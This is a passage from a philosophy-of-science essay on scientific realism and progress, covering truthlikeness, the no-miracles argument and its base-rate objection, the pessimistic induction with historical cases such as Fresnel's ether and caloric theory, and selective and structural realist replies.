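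We cannot reject the new words just because Miller defined them in terms of the old ones. Someone who grew up with "Minnesotan" could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", so neither vocabulary is logically more basic. Physicists have a similar choice, since they can formulate classical mechanics with either mass and position or mass and momentum as its basic quantities. Truthlikeness would be of little help to realism if how close Newton's theory is to the truth depended on that choice.

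Some realists reply that heat, rain and wind are genuine properties of the world, whereas being Minnesotan is not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that developed science finds out which properties are genuine. But scientists then have to estimate which properties are genuine as well. If they know only that it is raining, the ordinary vocabulary gives them a good reason to prefer "cold, rainy and windy" to "cold, dry and windy", since the two descriptions differ only about rain. In the new vocabulary, knowing that it is raining is not a good reason for this preference, because if the weather is also hot and windy, "cold, rainy and windy" has three mistakes and "cold, dry and windy" has two.

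Scientists could give each vocabulary a probability of being the right one, perhaps favouring properties that take part in causes and effects. Even if they knew the weather completely, they would expect "cold, rainy and windy" to be closer to the truth than "cold, dry and still" only if they gave the ordinary vocabulary a probability above one half. Doing so is easy enough for weather but harder for gravity, because physicists decide which properties are fundamental partly by using the theories they want to assess.

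Tichý replied that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities. On his view, lying one step from "hot, rainy and windy" is part of what makes "cold, rainy and windy" the possibility it is. The two rankings then do not contradict each other, because they rank different things. But this view has consequences that are hard to accept. People who observe the same weather may end up close to the truth or far from it only because of the language they speak. Mechanics based on mass and position would also be a different theory from mechanics based on mass and momentum.

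Niiniluoto accepts that truthlikeness is relative to a question and a vocabulary. Like Raclavský in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, he rejects Miller's demand that a ranking should stay the same when translated into another vocabulary. For example, someone choosing what to wear wants to know about heat, rain and wind. A gardener whose plants need rain in hot weather and dry soil in cold weather wants to know whether the weather is Minnesotan (hot and rainy, or cold and dry), and "cold, dry and still" gives the right answer to that question.

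This is the most convincing reply, but it limits realists to claiming that one false theory is closer to the truth than another only on a particular question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that truthlikeness cannot determine which vocabulary to use. Miller's objection does not affect an answer that is exactly right, because such an answer contains no mistakes in any vocabulary. Einstein's figure for the advance of Mercury's perihelion is therefore still closer to the truth than Newton's. But if general relativity as a whole is false, as many physicists expect, we can call it closer to the truth than Newton's theory only after choosing the questions on which to compare them.

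### Whether other measures are easier to apply

Peirce's followers measure progress against the opinion on which inquiry would finally settle, which is no easier to recognise than the truth. Most scientists believed Newton's mechanics for two centuries, so long agreement does not show that inquiry has finished. Peirceans could use Niiniluoto's formula with the probability that inquiry would settle on each answer, but those probabilities would be just as hard to find. Measuring progress by usefulness does not avoid the problem if, as Russell thought, usefulness is at least as hard to judge as truth.

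Laudan's measure has the advantage that scientists can usually tell when a theory implies something they have observed. But without clear criteria for weighting problems, his goal looks semantically utopian by his later classification. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, also found it very difficult to say exactly what makes a theory successful, yet he accepted that science is by and large successful. That was reasonable, because there are clear cases of success. There are also clear cases of nearness to the truth, such as an estimate of nine planets compared with an estimate of nine billion. Laudan's measure works best where the weights given to problems don't affect the result, as with Mercury's orbit.

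Predictive accuracy is even easier to judge. Astronomers can compare the predicted advance of Mercury's perihelion with the observed one. If scientists give probabilities instead of a single figure, they can use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each answer and its truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). If there are 8 planets, and the earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gave 0.2 to that answer, the penalty is 0.49 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.14. The Brier score doesn't take into account how close a wrong answer is to the true one, so someone certain that there are 7 planets gets the same penalty of 2 as someone certain that there are none.

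The philosopher James M. Joyce defended such rules in 1998, arguing that people with a nearly correct belief also tend to have more true beliefs about related matters. For example, someone who thinks the Earth's orbit is an ellipse will also believe correctly that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Graham Oddie's 2019 objection that adding up accuracy over all the answers does not always rank false theories correctly. Giving some answers more weight does not solve this, because which answers are close to the truth depends on what the truth is.

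Scoring predictions of single figures also requires choosing which quantities to predict. Suppose forecaster A predicts a temperature 2 degrees too high at both noon and midnight. Forecaster B is 3 degrees too high at noon and 3 degrees too low at midnight. A is more accurate at both times. But for the average of the two temperatures, A is wrong by 2 degrees and B is right. For an average that counts midnight twice, A is wrong by 2 degrees and B by 1. Anyone who knows these two averages can calculate both temperatures, so the averages contain the same information. Miller's difficulty therefore affects measures of predictive accuracy as well as measures of truthlikeness.

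People can often decide how to judge a forecast by asking what they need it for. A gardener worried about frost wants to know the midnight temperature, and can find out the next morning how far off each forecaster was. Physicists who estimate how close a theory of gravity is to the truth can also test its predictions, but they can never directly measure how wrong the theory is about gravity itself.

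## Whether truth explains scientific success

Realists need indirect evidence that theories get closer to the truth. They usually point to empirical success and argue that theories would be unlikely to predict so well unless they were at least approximately true.

### The no-miracles argument

In 1975 Hilary Putnam wrote that every philosophy except realism makes the success of science "a miracle". *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* notes that he was still a realist then and later changed his mind. Niiniluoto sets out the argument as follows:

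1. Many scientific theories are empirically successful.
2. The best explanation of their success is that they are true or close to the truth.
3. We should therefore conclude, at least for now, that these theories are close to the truth.

The reasoning resembles what Peirce called abduction. If a surprising fact is what we would expect if some hypothesis were true, we have reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Peirce thought such reasoning could easily go wrong, so he wanted severe tests of the hypothesis to follow. Niiniluoto also gives a comparative version, in which one theory's greater success is a reason to think it is closer to the truth than its rival. This version suits the debate about progress better, because neither theory has to be true.

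Putnam's form of the argument counts any kind of success, including some that needs no explanation. Asaph Hall's law of gravity gave the right figure for Mercury because Hall had chosen its exponent to do so. Psillos (2009), in *Thinking about the ultimate argument for realism*, says that the argument's first authors put no special stress on novel predictions, and that Alan Musgrave made them the crucial test in 1988. According to *Why Is It Rational to Believe Scientific Theories Are True?*, Musgrave restricts the argument to theories that correctly predict facts nobody used in constructing them. The premises then become:

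1. Some theories correctly predict facts that played no part in their construction.
2. Their authors could not have arranged this agreement, and the best explanation of it is that the theories are true or close to the truth.
3. We should therefore conclude that these theories are close to the truth.

It is debatable whether Mercury's orbit passes this test for general relativity. Einstein had no constant to adjust, but he knew the figure of 43 arcseconds, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso had checked an earlier version of the theory against it and got only 18. The bending of starlight is a clearer case. Einstein predicted in 1915 that light grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. Nobody measured the effect until the eclipse of 1919, when the results favoured Einstein.

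Laudan asked why a theory that is only close to the truth should succeed at all. If a theory is exactly true, everything that follows from it is true, including its predictions. Niiniluoto thinks a theory close to the truth will make predictions that are approximately right, or right on average. Saatsi's hidden network is a counterexample to any simple rule of this kind, because the theory closer to the truth predicts worse. Closeness to the truth explains success only when a theory is right about the features its predictions depend on.

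### Explaining success when truth is success

If truth explains success, better predictions are evidence of progress towards the truth, which gives Niiniluoto's estimates of progress a basis. The explanation fails if truth and success are the same thing. In 1986 Arthur Fine suggested that anti-realists could use the realist's explanation but read "true" as pragmatists do. Niiniluoto replies that "the theory succeeds because it is true" would then mean that the theory succeeds because it succeeds. This reply applies to James where he equates the true with the useful.

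Chang has a partial answer, because on his definition the truth of a statement depends on all the coherent activities it supports. Its success in one activity could be an instance of this wider reliability. If so, the success was not a fluke and we can expect more of it, but the definition doesn't explain what makes the statement reliable. Van Fraassen's notion of empirical adequacy has the same limitation. Niiniluoto objects that it "explains" why some of a theory's observable consequences are true by adding that all of them are.

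### Kitcher's map

Kitcher argues from everyday success. In *Pragmatism and Realism*, he imagines a woman who has already led us to Memorial Hall, so we know which building she means by the name. We take her to a part of the neighbourhood she has never seen, give her a map, and ask her to lead us back while thinking aloud. She connects a symbol on the map with something in front of her, decides where to turn, does the same at the next corner, and eventually reaches the hall.

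We can explain why the map reader succeeded because we can see the map, the streets and her choices. She was good at reading maps, the symbols corresponded to parts of the neighbourhood, and the map correctly showed how those parts were related. This correspondence is easy to explain, because surveyors and mapmakers created it when they measured the area.

He then applies the explanation to us. We see other people come and go while the streets remain, and conclude that the streets do not depend on them. We are no different from those people, so anyone watching us would explain our successes the same way. On this view, a geneticist with a genetic map is like the woman with the street map.

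The argument depends on what Kitcher calls "world-adjusting" success, meaning reaching goals that people could not reach before, rather than on cultural success. Our surroundings often frustrate our efforts, so when a representation regularly helps us overcome an obstacle, its success needs an explanation. A doctrine, by contrast, may spread just because people find it comforting. Judging by the hundreds of papers about it, polywater had cultural success for a few years, but nobody could use it to achieve anything.

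### From buildings to electrons

Nobody can look at an electron to check whether a theory describes it correctly, the way anyone can check a street map against the streets. Kitcher addresses this problem with what he calls the Galilean strategy, which Magnus (2003) examines in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*. In 1610 Galileo had to persuade people that the points of light he saw near Jupiter were moons, not faults in his telescope. He could point the telescope at a distant building and let people confirm the details from close by. Nobody who had seen this in Venice worried that telescopes might fail in London. Galileo then argued that the difference between the Earth and the heavens mattered no more to whether the telescope worked than the difference between the two cities.

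Kitcher compares the inference from success to truth to a telescope, which we can test on things we are able to check by other means. Someone can form theories about things that are temporarily out of sight, note which theories succeed, and later go and look. Kitcher thinks they would find that successful theories are usually true. If we have no reason to think this connection fails for things we can't see, we may also rely on it for electrons.

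False beliefs can be useful too. Magnus gives the example of a smoker who gives up because he believes that evil aliens will strike him down if he lights another cigarette. Kitcher excludes such cases by limiting what counts as success:

- The success must be in prediction or in guiding interventions.
- It must extend over a wide range of applications that require fine distinctions.
- The tasks must leave little room for error.
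- The success must not come from errors that cancel out.

Magnus thinks Kitcher's strategy needs a further premise, a positive reason to expect that what holds for observable things also holds for unobservable ones. Microscopes meet this requirement. Technicians can gradually shrink a metal grid until it is too small to see unaided, and the microscope still shows a grid. We also use the same instrument, with lenses made of the same glass, to look at a coin and at a single-celled animal. Theories have no such common material. A successful theory about who is behind a door may have little in common with a successful theory about electrons, so van Fraassen can reasonably decline to generalise from one to the other. The strategy is therefore convincing for cells, and for much that electron microscopes show, but less so for the curvature of spacetime.

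In *What Is Kitcher’s Real Realist Really a Realist about?*, Egg tries to extend the strategy by appealing to causes. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle, the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to vanish in a kind of radioactive decay. Enrico Fermi built a successful theory on the idea, yet as late as 1948 one physicist wrote that not everyone in the field would claim to believe in neutrinos. In the 1950s Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan looked for the effects of neutrinos striking protons. Each collision should produce a positron and a neutron, which cause two signals in a detector. They found the signals and checked whether anything else could have caused either of them. Egg compares this to working out which of a few friends took the last beer from the fridge.

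Egg would accept only unobservable things that we can identify by their effects. This is a sensible limit, but the resulting realism is modest. Physicists may know that something leaves one reaction and causes another without knowing what it is, and a full account of the neutrino requires quantum field theory. Suárez (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Galilean Strategy, and Representation*, also accepts that unobservable things exist, but thinks that Kitcher's arguments for his realism support only a deflationary version of it.

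### Selection by testing

Van Fraassen offered a Darwinian explanation of success in 1980. Scientists abandon theories that predict badly, so it is no miracle that the ones they still use predict well. He compared the surviving theories to mice that run from cats. Mice that did not run left no descendants, so we can explain why today's mice run without supposing that they understand cats.

Selection explains why the theories scientists keep are generally successful. If physicists discard every theory that fails, the surviving theories will have a good record whether or not they are true. But selection does not explain why any particular theory succeeds. Jarrett Leplin made this point in 1997 with the example of Wimbledon finalists. The qualifying rounds explain why the finalists as a group are good, but to explain why one of them plays well, we have to mention things like strength and technique.

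Selection also gives no reason to expect success in tests of a new kind. Suppose 1,000 theories each have an even chance of passing any test. After ten tests, about one of them will have passed them all by luck, and scientists will keep it. Its chance of passing the eleventh is still one half. General relativity later passed tests that nobody could have carried out when physicists first accepted it, such as the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. A theory kept only by luck would probably have failed at least one of them. Niiniluoto objects that van Fraassen's appeal to selection does not identify any lasting feature of a theory that would explain such a record.

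The same issue arises for machine-learning systems that predict well. AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a 2020 competition, half of its predictions placed the protein's backbone to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. Training explains how the system came to predict well, but not which features of the trained system make its predictions correct. Rowbottom and two colleagues argue that if the no-miracles argument works for theories, it also works for such systems and supports concluding that AlphaFold2 accurately represents proteins. They do not say that either argument is sound. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a weaker version, using the weather-forecasting system GraphCast as an example. In this version, success supports only the conclusion that a system has "quasi-representations", which would be representations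 if they were about anything. Anti-realists can accept that conclusion too.

### The deflationist explanation

Deflationists explain a theory's success by restating the theory's claims. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, report Simon Blackburn's view that the roundness of the world best explains the success of the hypothesis that the world is round. On his view, adding that the hypothesis is true explains nothing further.

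In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn discusses an example from the deflationist Paul Horwich. Bill wants a beer and believes he can get one by nodding to the bartender, so he nods. He can in fact get a beer by nodding, so he gets one. We could add that Bill's belief was true, but the explanation is complete without that. The same goes for a single scientific prediction. Einstein's prediction of how much the Sun bends starlight succeeded because the Sun does bend it by that amount, and it does so because mass curves spacetime.

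Peter Lipton, whom Magnus quotes, points out that scientific explanations usually give causes. The truth of a theory entails its predictions but does not cause them to come true.

Deflationists have more trouble explaining the general pattern. They can say that successful theories tend to be true, and treat this as shorthand for a long list: chemists succeed because there are atoms, geneticists because there are genes, and so on. Kitcher objects with the example of Ophelia, who uses a map of Elsinore to find the brook, the chapel and the graveyard, and almost never gets lost. He says that deflationists leave it a mystery why the routes she chooses from the map regularly take her where she wants to go, whereas the correspondence between the map and Elsinore explains every case in the same way.

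Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, replies that Ophelia's success is no mystery, because the map leads her to take the path past the willows and that path goes to the brook. Whitcomb adds that deflationists can unify the successes of everyone who uses the map by noting that they all believe it to be accurate. This reply is weak, because people who trusted a bad map would share that belief and get lost. Wrenn's better version is that Ophelia succeeds because things in Elsinore tend to be where she thinks they are. This explanation covers all her journeys and requires no special property of truth.

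Wrenn also argues that Kitcher's explanation includes an unnecessary appeal to causal history. For Kitcher, the symbols on a map refer to places because of their causal history. Suppose Ophelia has memorised the map, lightning destroys the part of her brain that stores it, and by a freak accident an exact duplicate forms in its place. The duplicate has no causal connection with Elsinore, yet Ophelia finds her way as well as before. Her success is explained by how her mental map fits the town now, not by how she acquired it. Deflationists still have to say what makes one of her beliefs a belief about the brook. Whitcomb regards this as a real problem for them and credits it largely to Hartry Field.

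Deflationists also have more to explain when a successful theory is false. They cannot explain the success of Newton's theory by repeating it, because gravity does not work quite as Newton said. They have to say how the world resembles his description, for example that slow bodies in weak gravity move almost as if a force pulled them together. Realists who accept the correspondence theory have to do the same, so this does not favour their theory. Whitcomb concludes that deflationism does not threaten realism about electrons, and he seems right, because a deflationist can say that electrons exist whether or not anyone believes in them. The no-miracles argument therefore does not establish the correspondence theory. It needs only the premise that theories succeed because the world is roughly as they describe it.

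### The base-rate objection

In 2000 Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument ignores how common true theories are. He compared it to a mistake people make about medical tests. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive, but only one of them will have the disease. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having it, although the test seems very reliable.

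Now suppose that scientists have 10,000 candidate theories and that 1% of them are true. If all 100 true theories succeed, and so do 5% of the 9,900 false ones, there will be 100 true successes and 495 false ones. A successful theory then has a 100/595, or about 17%, chance of being true. In general,

P(T | S) = P(S | T) × P(T) / (P(S | T) × P(T) + P(S | not T) × P(not T))

where T means that a theory is true and S that it is successful. The table keeps the same success rates and changes only the share of true theories, which is the base rate.

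| True theories among the candidates | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 95% |

Magnus and Callender think this leaves realists with a dilemma. If realists can find the base rate, they must have some other way of telling which theories are true, so they do not need the argument. If they cannot, they have to assume that a good share of theories are true, which anti-realists deny. Magnus and Callender recommend giving up such "wholesale" arguments and asking about one kind of thing at a time. The case for atoms, for instance, would rest on Einstein's theory of Brownian motion and Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908.

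The objection is less serious for claims about progress. In the example, success raises a theory's chance of being true from 1% to 17%. The theory is still probably false, but such a success can make it a better estimate than a rival that failed. Realists who claim that present theories are probably true, or nearly true, need a fuller answer.

### Realist answers

*The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) answers that realists defend only well-established theories, not current theories in general. This restriction makes a high base rate of true theories more plausible, but anti-realists can still ask how many well-established theories are true. And if scientists call a theory well established mainly because it succeeds, nearly all such theories will succeed whether or not they are true.

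Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, points out that Howson's objection treats theories as if they were picked at random. Scientists do not choose theories that way, and their high rate of success suggests that their methods favour true ones. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports the reply that such a bias does not determine the base rate. If scientists' methods made true theories ten times as common among the candidates, a share of one in a million would rise only to one in 100,000.

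In 2018 Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann gave a better answer, based on how often theories succeed in a whole field of research. Let k be the highest success rate that false theories could have. Every successful theory is either true or false, so the overall success rate cannot exceed the share of true theories plus k. It follows that

P(T) ≥ P(S) − k

If 30% of the theories that scientists test in a field succeed, and no more than 5% of the false ones do, at least 25% of the theories must be true. If exactly 5% of the false theories and all the true ones succeed, a successful theory has about an 88% chance of being true. In the example where that chance was 17%, only about 6% of the theories succeeded. When all true theories succeed, a successful theory is more likely true than false if the overall success rate is more than twice the rate for false theories.

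This meets the logical objection, because scientists can in principle observe the success rate without first knowing which theories are true. But measuring that rate requires counting theories, and Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to do this. They ask how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been. Dyck, in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, also thinks that a purely probabilistic version of the argument is unlikely to succeed.

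Florian Boge raised a different doubt in 2020. If a few weather forecasters in ancient Greece had been somewhat successful, we would not expect a new forecaster to succeed merely because she also talked about the weather. Nyström thinks Boge's challenges fail. As scientists test more theories in a field, people's initial opinions about its success rate matter less, so sceptics can wait for more results. This answer is fair where a field has many similar theories, but physicists have tested few fundamental theories of gravity. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, likewise finds that the argument's strength depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories have been.

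The result also depends heavily on k, the share of false theories that succeed. If k is 20% and the overall success rate is still 30%, a successful theory has only about a 42% chance of being true. Realists can lower k by counting only novel predictions as success, since a false theory is less likely to make them correctly, but fewer theories then count as successful. Anti-realists who use the pessimistic induction argue that k is high, because many successful theories of the past turned out to be false.

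## What past theory changes show

The pessimistic induction is the argument that present theories are probably false because many successful past theories were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes a popular version from a dispute in 1890s Paris about the "bankruptcy of science". Leo Tolstoy wrote in 1893 that, unless his century was an exception, later generations would regard some of its science much as his own regarded medieval scholasticism. The physiologist Charles Richet answered with an optimistic induction. He pointed out that in 1823 two scientists had been almost certain that nobody would ever isolate the substance that colours blood, but forty years later others had isolated and analysed haemoglobin. His example shows that science can answer questions that once looked hopeless, but not that theories about hidden causes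 last. Richet himself thought that science dealt only with phenomena.

### Laudan's list

In 1981 Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that described things that, by present standards, do not exist. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, the vital forces of physiology, the caloric theory of heat, and the ethers that supposedly carried light and electromagnetic effects. He thought that such theories far outnumbered the successful ones whose central terms referred to real things. He also gave examples of unsuccessful theories about things that do exist, such as the atomic theory, which was so unsuccessful in the eighteenth century that most chemists abandoned it.

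Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well in a variety of explanations, led to confirmed predictions and covered a broad range of facts. Many realists shorten his list by counting only theories that belong to a mature science and made novel predictions. These requirements exclude the theory of the four humours, but Fresnel's theory of light and the caloric theory of heat are harder to exclude.

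The argument does not have to assume that present theories are true, even when they are used to reject old ones. Kyle Stanford (2003) makes the argument without that assumption in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*. Successful theories of the same subject have contradicted one another, and at most one theory in such a set can be true. If five successful theories of light all contradicted one another, at least four of them are false, whatever light is.

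This does not settle k, the share of false theories that succeed, on which the no-miracles argument depends. Twelve successful false theories would make k 80% if scientists had proposed 15 false theories, but only 1% if they had proposed 1,200. Peter Lewis raised a difficulty of this kind in 2001. Even if most successful theories of the past were false, a larger share of present ones may be true if true theories are now more common among the candidates, and pessimists have to assume that they are not.

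### Fresnel's waves in the ether

In 1818 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a prize competition with a theory in which light is a wave in the ether, a medium that fills all space. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, preferred the theory that light consists of particles. He worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from that centre, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Nobody had used the spot in constructing the theory, so the prediction meets Musgrave's requirement for novelty.

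Fresnel later derived formulas for how strongly a surface such as glass reflects light. Leaving out the signs, they are

r₁ = sin(i − t) / sin(i + t)

r₂ = tan(i − t) / tan(i + t)

Here i is the angle of the incoming ray and t is the angle of the ray inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The ratio of the reflected wave's height to the incoming wave's height is r₁ for light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the rays, and r₂ for light that vibrates within that plane. When a ray strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, t is about 28.1 degrees, r₁ is 0.303 and r₂ is 0.092. Brightness is proportional to the square of a wave's height, so the glass reflects 9.2% of the first kind of light and 0.8% of the second.

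In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light is a wave in the electromagnetic field. His theory yields the same formulas for glass as Fresnel's, and physicists still use them. But Fresnel thought light was a vibration in a material ether, which physicists no longer believe exists.

### The caloric theory of heat

Lavoisier and many of his contemporaries thought that heat was a fluid, caloric, which made bodies expand by pushing their particles apart. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound. Newton had calculated it as √(p/ρ), where p is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. At 0 °C this gives 280 metres per second, but sound travels at about 331. In 1816 Laplace explained that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for heat to escape. He thought that the compression squeezed out hidden caloric, which warmed the air and raised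 its pressure further. The corrected formula is

speed = √(γp/ρ)

where γ compares the heat needed to warm air by one degree at constant pressure with the heat needed at constant volume. With the modern value of 1.40 for γ, the formula gives 331 metres per second.

Sadi Carnot relied on caloric more heavily in 1824. He compared a steam engine to a waterwheel, with caloric falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser. He concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures. To prove this, he imagined an engine that did better than an ideal, reversible one. Such an engine could drive the reversible one backwards, return all the caloric to the boiler and still have work to spare, which would be perpetual motion.

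The conclusion is correct, but the proof wrongly assumes that all the caloric leaving the boiler reaches the condenser. An engine turns some of the heat into work. If the boiler is at 373 kelvins (100 °C) and the condenser at 293 (20 °C), at most 21.4 of every 100 joules leaving the boiler become work. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius repaired the proof by replacing the conservation of caloric with the principle that heat does not pass by itself from a cold body to a hot one.

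### Crediting success to the parts that scientists kept

Selective realists answer the pessimistic induction by crediting each old theory's success to the parts that later scientists kept. They conclude that we should believe the corresponding parts of present theories, but they disagree about which parts these are.

Some philosophers look for real entities that the terms of past theories referred to. In 1982 Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg suggested that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field, because the field does what physicists thought the ether did. Kitcher argues that a term's reference can vary between uses. Fresnel's "light waves" referred to electromagnetic waves when he meant light, whatever it consists of, but to nothing when he meant vibrating particles of ether. Psillos requires a term's referent to fit at least the part of the description that is essential to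 its causal role. He thinks that the field fits this core description of the ether, as a carrier of light waves, but that nothing fits that of phlogiston.

Kitcher and Psillos also look for the assumptions that a theory's success depended on. Poisson's calculation requires waves that spread out and add together, but no assumption about what the ether is made of. Laplace's correction requires only that rapid compression warms air, whether or not a fluid causes the warming.

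Structural realists look for equations that survive a change of theory. Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1900 that Fresnel's laws of reflection had survived in Maxwell's theory, although physicists interpreted them differently. He concluded that science can discover real relations between things but not the nature of the things themselves. John Worrall revived this view in 1989. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had objected to a similar preference for equations among scientists who distrusted atoms. He argued that if history is a reason to distrust hypotheses, it is also a reason to distrust equations, unless they survive. If survival justifies trust, it may justify trust in atoms as well as in equations.

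Carnot's work is a harder case, because his proof used an assumption that physicists later gave up. A structural realist can still find something in it that lasted. Carnot believed that caloric passes from the boiler to the condenser without loss. In an ideal engine this is true of entropy, though nobody could have said so in 1824, because Clausius didn't define entropy until 1865. The entropy a body gains or loses in such an engine is the heat it exchanges divided by its temperature, so the boiler loses 0.268 joules per kelvin (100 J / 373 K) and the condenser gains the same amount (78.6 J / 293 K).

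### Stanford's objection from hindsight

Stanford argues that selective realists can pick out the right parts only because they know what came later. To decide what to believe now, we need a criterion that scientists could have applied to the old theories at the time. He thinks that scientists' own judgements about which parts were indispensable have a poor record:

- Maxwell insisted in his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* that energy travelling between bodies must be in some material medium on the way.
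- Lavoisier found it difficult to conceive of heating and expansion without a real, very subtle fluid.
- The German biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that cells could develop differently only if each kind received different hereditary material. Biologists now know that nearly all the cells of a body carry the same DNA, and differ in which genes are active.

Stanford grants that "ether" may refer to the electromagnetic field. But if a term can refer to something real even when the theory is wrong about nearly everything except that thing's effects, then successful reference is no reason to trust current theories' descriptions of electrons or fields.

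He finds the same problem with structure. Francis Galton's law of inheritance held that each parent contributes a quarter of a person's heritage, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on. The law still predicts averages in some populations, but a child receives all its genes from its parents, half from each. Geneticists can recover Galton's fractions from modern theory, even though the fractions don't describe how inheritance works. If structural realists count any such recovery as the survival of structure, their claim that structure survives theory change is very weak.

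The best reply is to examine how scientists derived a successful prediction rather than what they found conceivable. Maxwell could not imagine waves without a material medium, but a reader in 1818 could have checked that Poisson's calculation assumed nothing about what the medium was made of. Weismann's record also looks better by this test. In 1887 he correctly predicted that egg and sperm cells must form with half the usual hereditary material. He derived this from the premise that fertilisation would otherwise double the amount in every generation, and did not need the premise that different cells of the body contain different hereditary material.

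Carnot's proof shows a limit of the reply. The test can show that an assumption played no part in a success, but an assumption that passes the test may still be false. Anyone who examined the proof in 1824 would have found that it relied on the conservation of caloric, which was false. A weaker premise would have been enough, but physicists did not formulate it for another quarter of a century. Chang, in a 2003 study of caloric, and others argue that some of the successes that realists cite rested on assumptions that scientists now reject.

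### Niiniluoto's argument from pairs of theories

Niiniluoto thinks that any part of a theory may change for the better, so he does not need to find parts that stay the same. Laudan cites individual theories that were successful but false, whereas Niiniluoto compares each theory with its successor. He thinks that phlogiston theory was closer to the truth than earlier theories, because it treated fire as a process rather than a substance, and that the oxygen theory was closer still. He concludes that every instance of the pessimistic induction is evidence for progress. Present theories may also be false, and their successors may be false but closer to the truth.

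We still need a way to tell whether the successor was closer to the truth. If we measure both theories by their distance from the present one, the latest change always counts as progress, because the present theory is at no distance from itself. Earlier changes may also wrongly count as progress. Suppose astronomers changed their count of the planets from 2 to 6 and then to 7. Measured from 7, each change was an improvement, but if there were really no planets, each change took them further from the truth.

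However, Niiniluoto does not need the present theory to be exactly true. Suppose it is a distance D from the truth, and distances follow the usual rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Measuring an old theory from the present theory instead of from the truth then changes its distance by at most D. So if theory B is nearer than theory A to the present theory by more than 2D, B is also nearer to the truth. In the example, 6 is nearer than 2 to the present answer by 4, so the ranking holds if the present answer is wrong by less than 2.

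That assumption is much weaker than assuming present theories are true, but it still places them fairly near the truth, which the pessimistic induction disputes. Niiniluoto also argues that later theories are usually more successful, and that greater truthlikeness best explains greater success. This avoids using present theories as the standard but relies on the comparative version of the no-miracles argument. Laudan could accept that success has grown and still reject the explanation. The record of replaced theories is therefore compatible with growing truthlikeness, but is evidence for it only for someone who already accepts some inference from success.

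### Saatsi's minimal realism

Saatsi replies to Stanford that realists need only claim progress in his sense, meaning that new theories predict better because they latch better onto unobservable reality, even if nobody yet knows what they get right about it. On his view, we know that our best theories latch onto the unobservable world, but not that any particular description of it is right.

Fresnel could make such progress without knowing what light was. His theory was right about enough features of light to predict the bright spot, Maxwell's was right about more, and the quantum theory of light that Richard Feynman helped develop improved on Maxwell's. Realists can agree on this order while disagreeing about whether the features are structural. Newton learned that falling bodies and tides have a common cause, but Saatsi thinks this knowledge does little to explain why Newton's theory predicted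 so well. He attributes its success to a resemblance to general relativity that Newton could not have known about.

Jarrett Leplin had made a similar retreat, inferring from a theory's novel predictions only that the theory is partly accurate. Stanford objected that nearly any theory is partly accurate, since even creationists divide organisms into species almost as biologists do. Saatsi's claim is less trivial because he requires the accurate part to explain the theory's success, which rules out a theory that predicted well by luck. But his realist knows only that a successful theory is right about something, without knowing which parts are right. That is enough to support a claim about progress, but not to decide whether to believe in a particular particle.

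### Barrett on Newton's theory inside Einstein's

Jeffrey Barrett (2008), in *Approximate Truth and Descriptive Nesting*, gives a precise account of that resemblance. In Einstein's theory, no force acts on a planet, which follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime. Newton's theory flatly contradicts this, but physicists can connect the two in three steps, through the force-free version of Newton's theory that Saatsi discusses:

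1. They curve spacetime in just the way that makes the planet's Newtonian path the straightest one available.
2. They rewrite Newton's law relating gravity to matter in the same terms. In suitable units it becomes R_ab = 4πρt_ab, where R_ab describes curvature, ρ is the density of matter and t_ab measures time.
3. They take Einstein's law, R_ab − ½Rg_ab = 8πT_ab, and let the speed of light grow without limit. Here g_ab describes distances in spacetime, R is a single number calculated from the curvature, and T_ab describes matter and energy. As the limit on speed disappears, space becomes flat and Einstein's law turns into the rewritten Newtonian one.

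Barrett calls such a connection descriptive nesting. He says an old theory is approximately true, relative to its successor, in whatever respects the successor preserves it. There is no single degree of approximation, because one can compare the same two theories in several ways. In the history of physics, predictions, entities and structures have each survived some theory changes and plausibly been lost in others. Barrett thinks this is why rival schools can always find examples in their favour.

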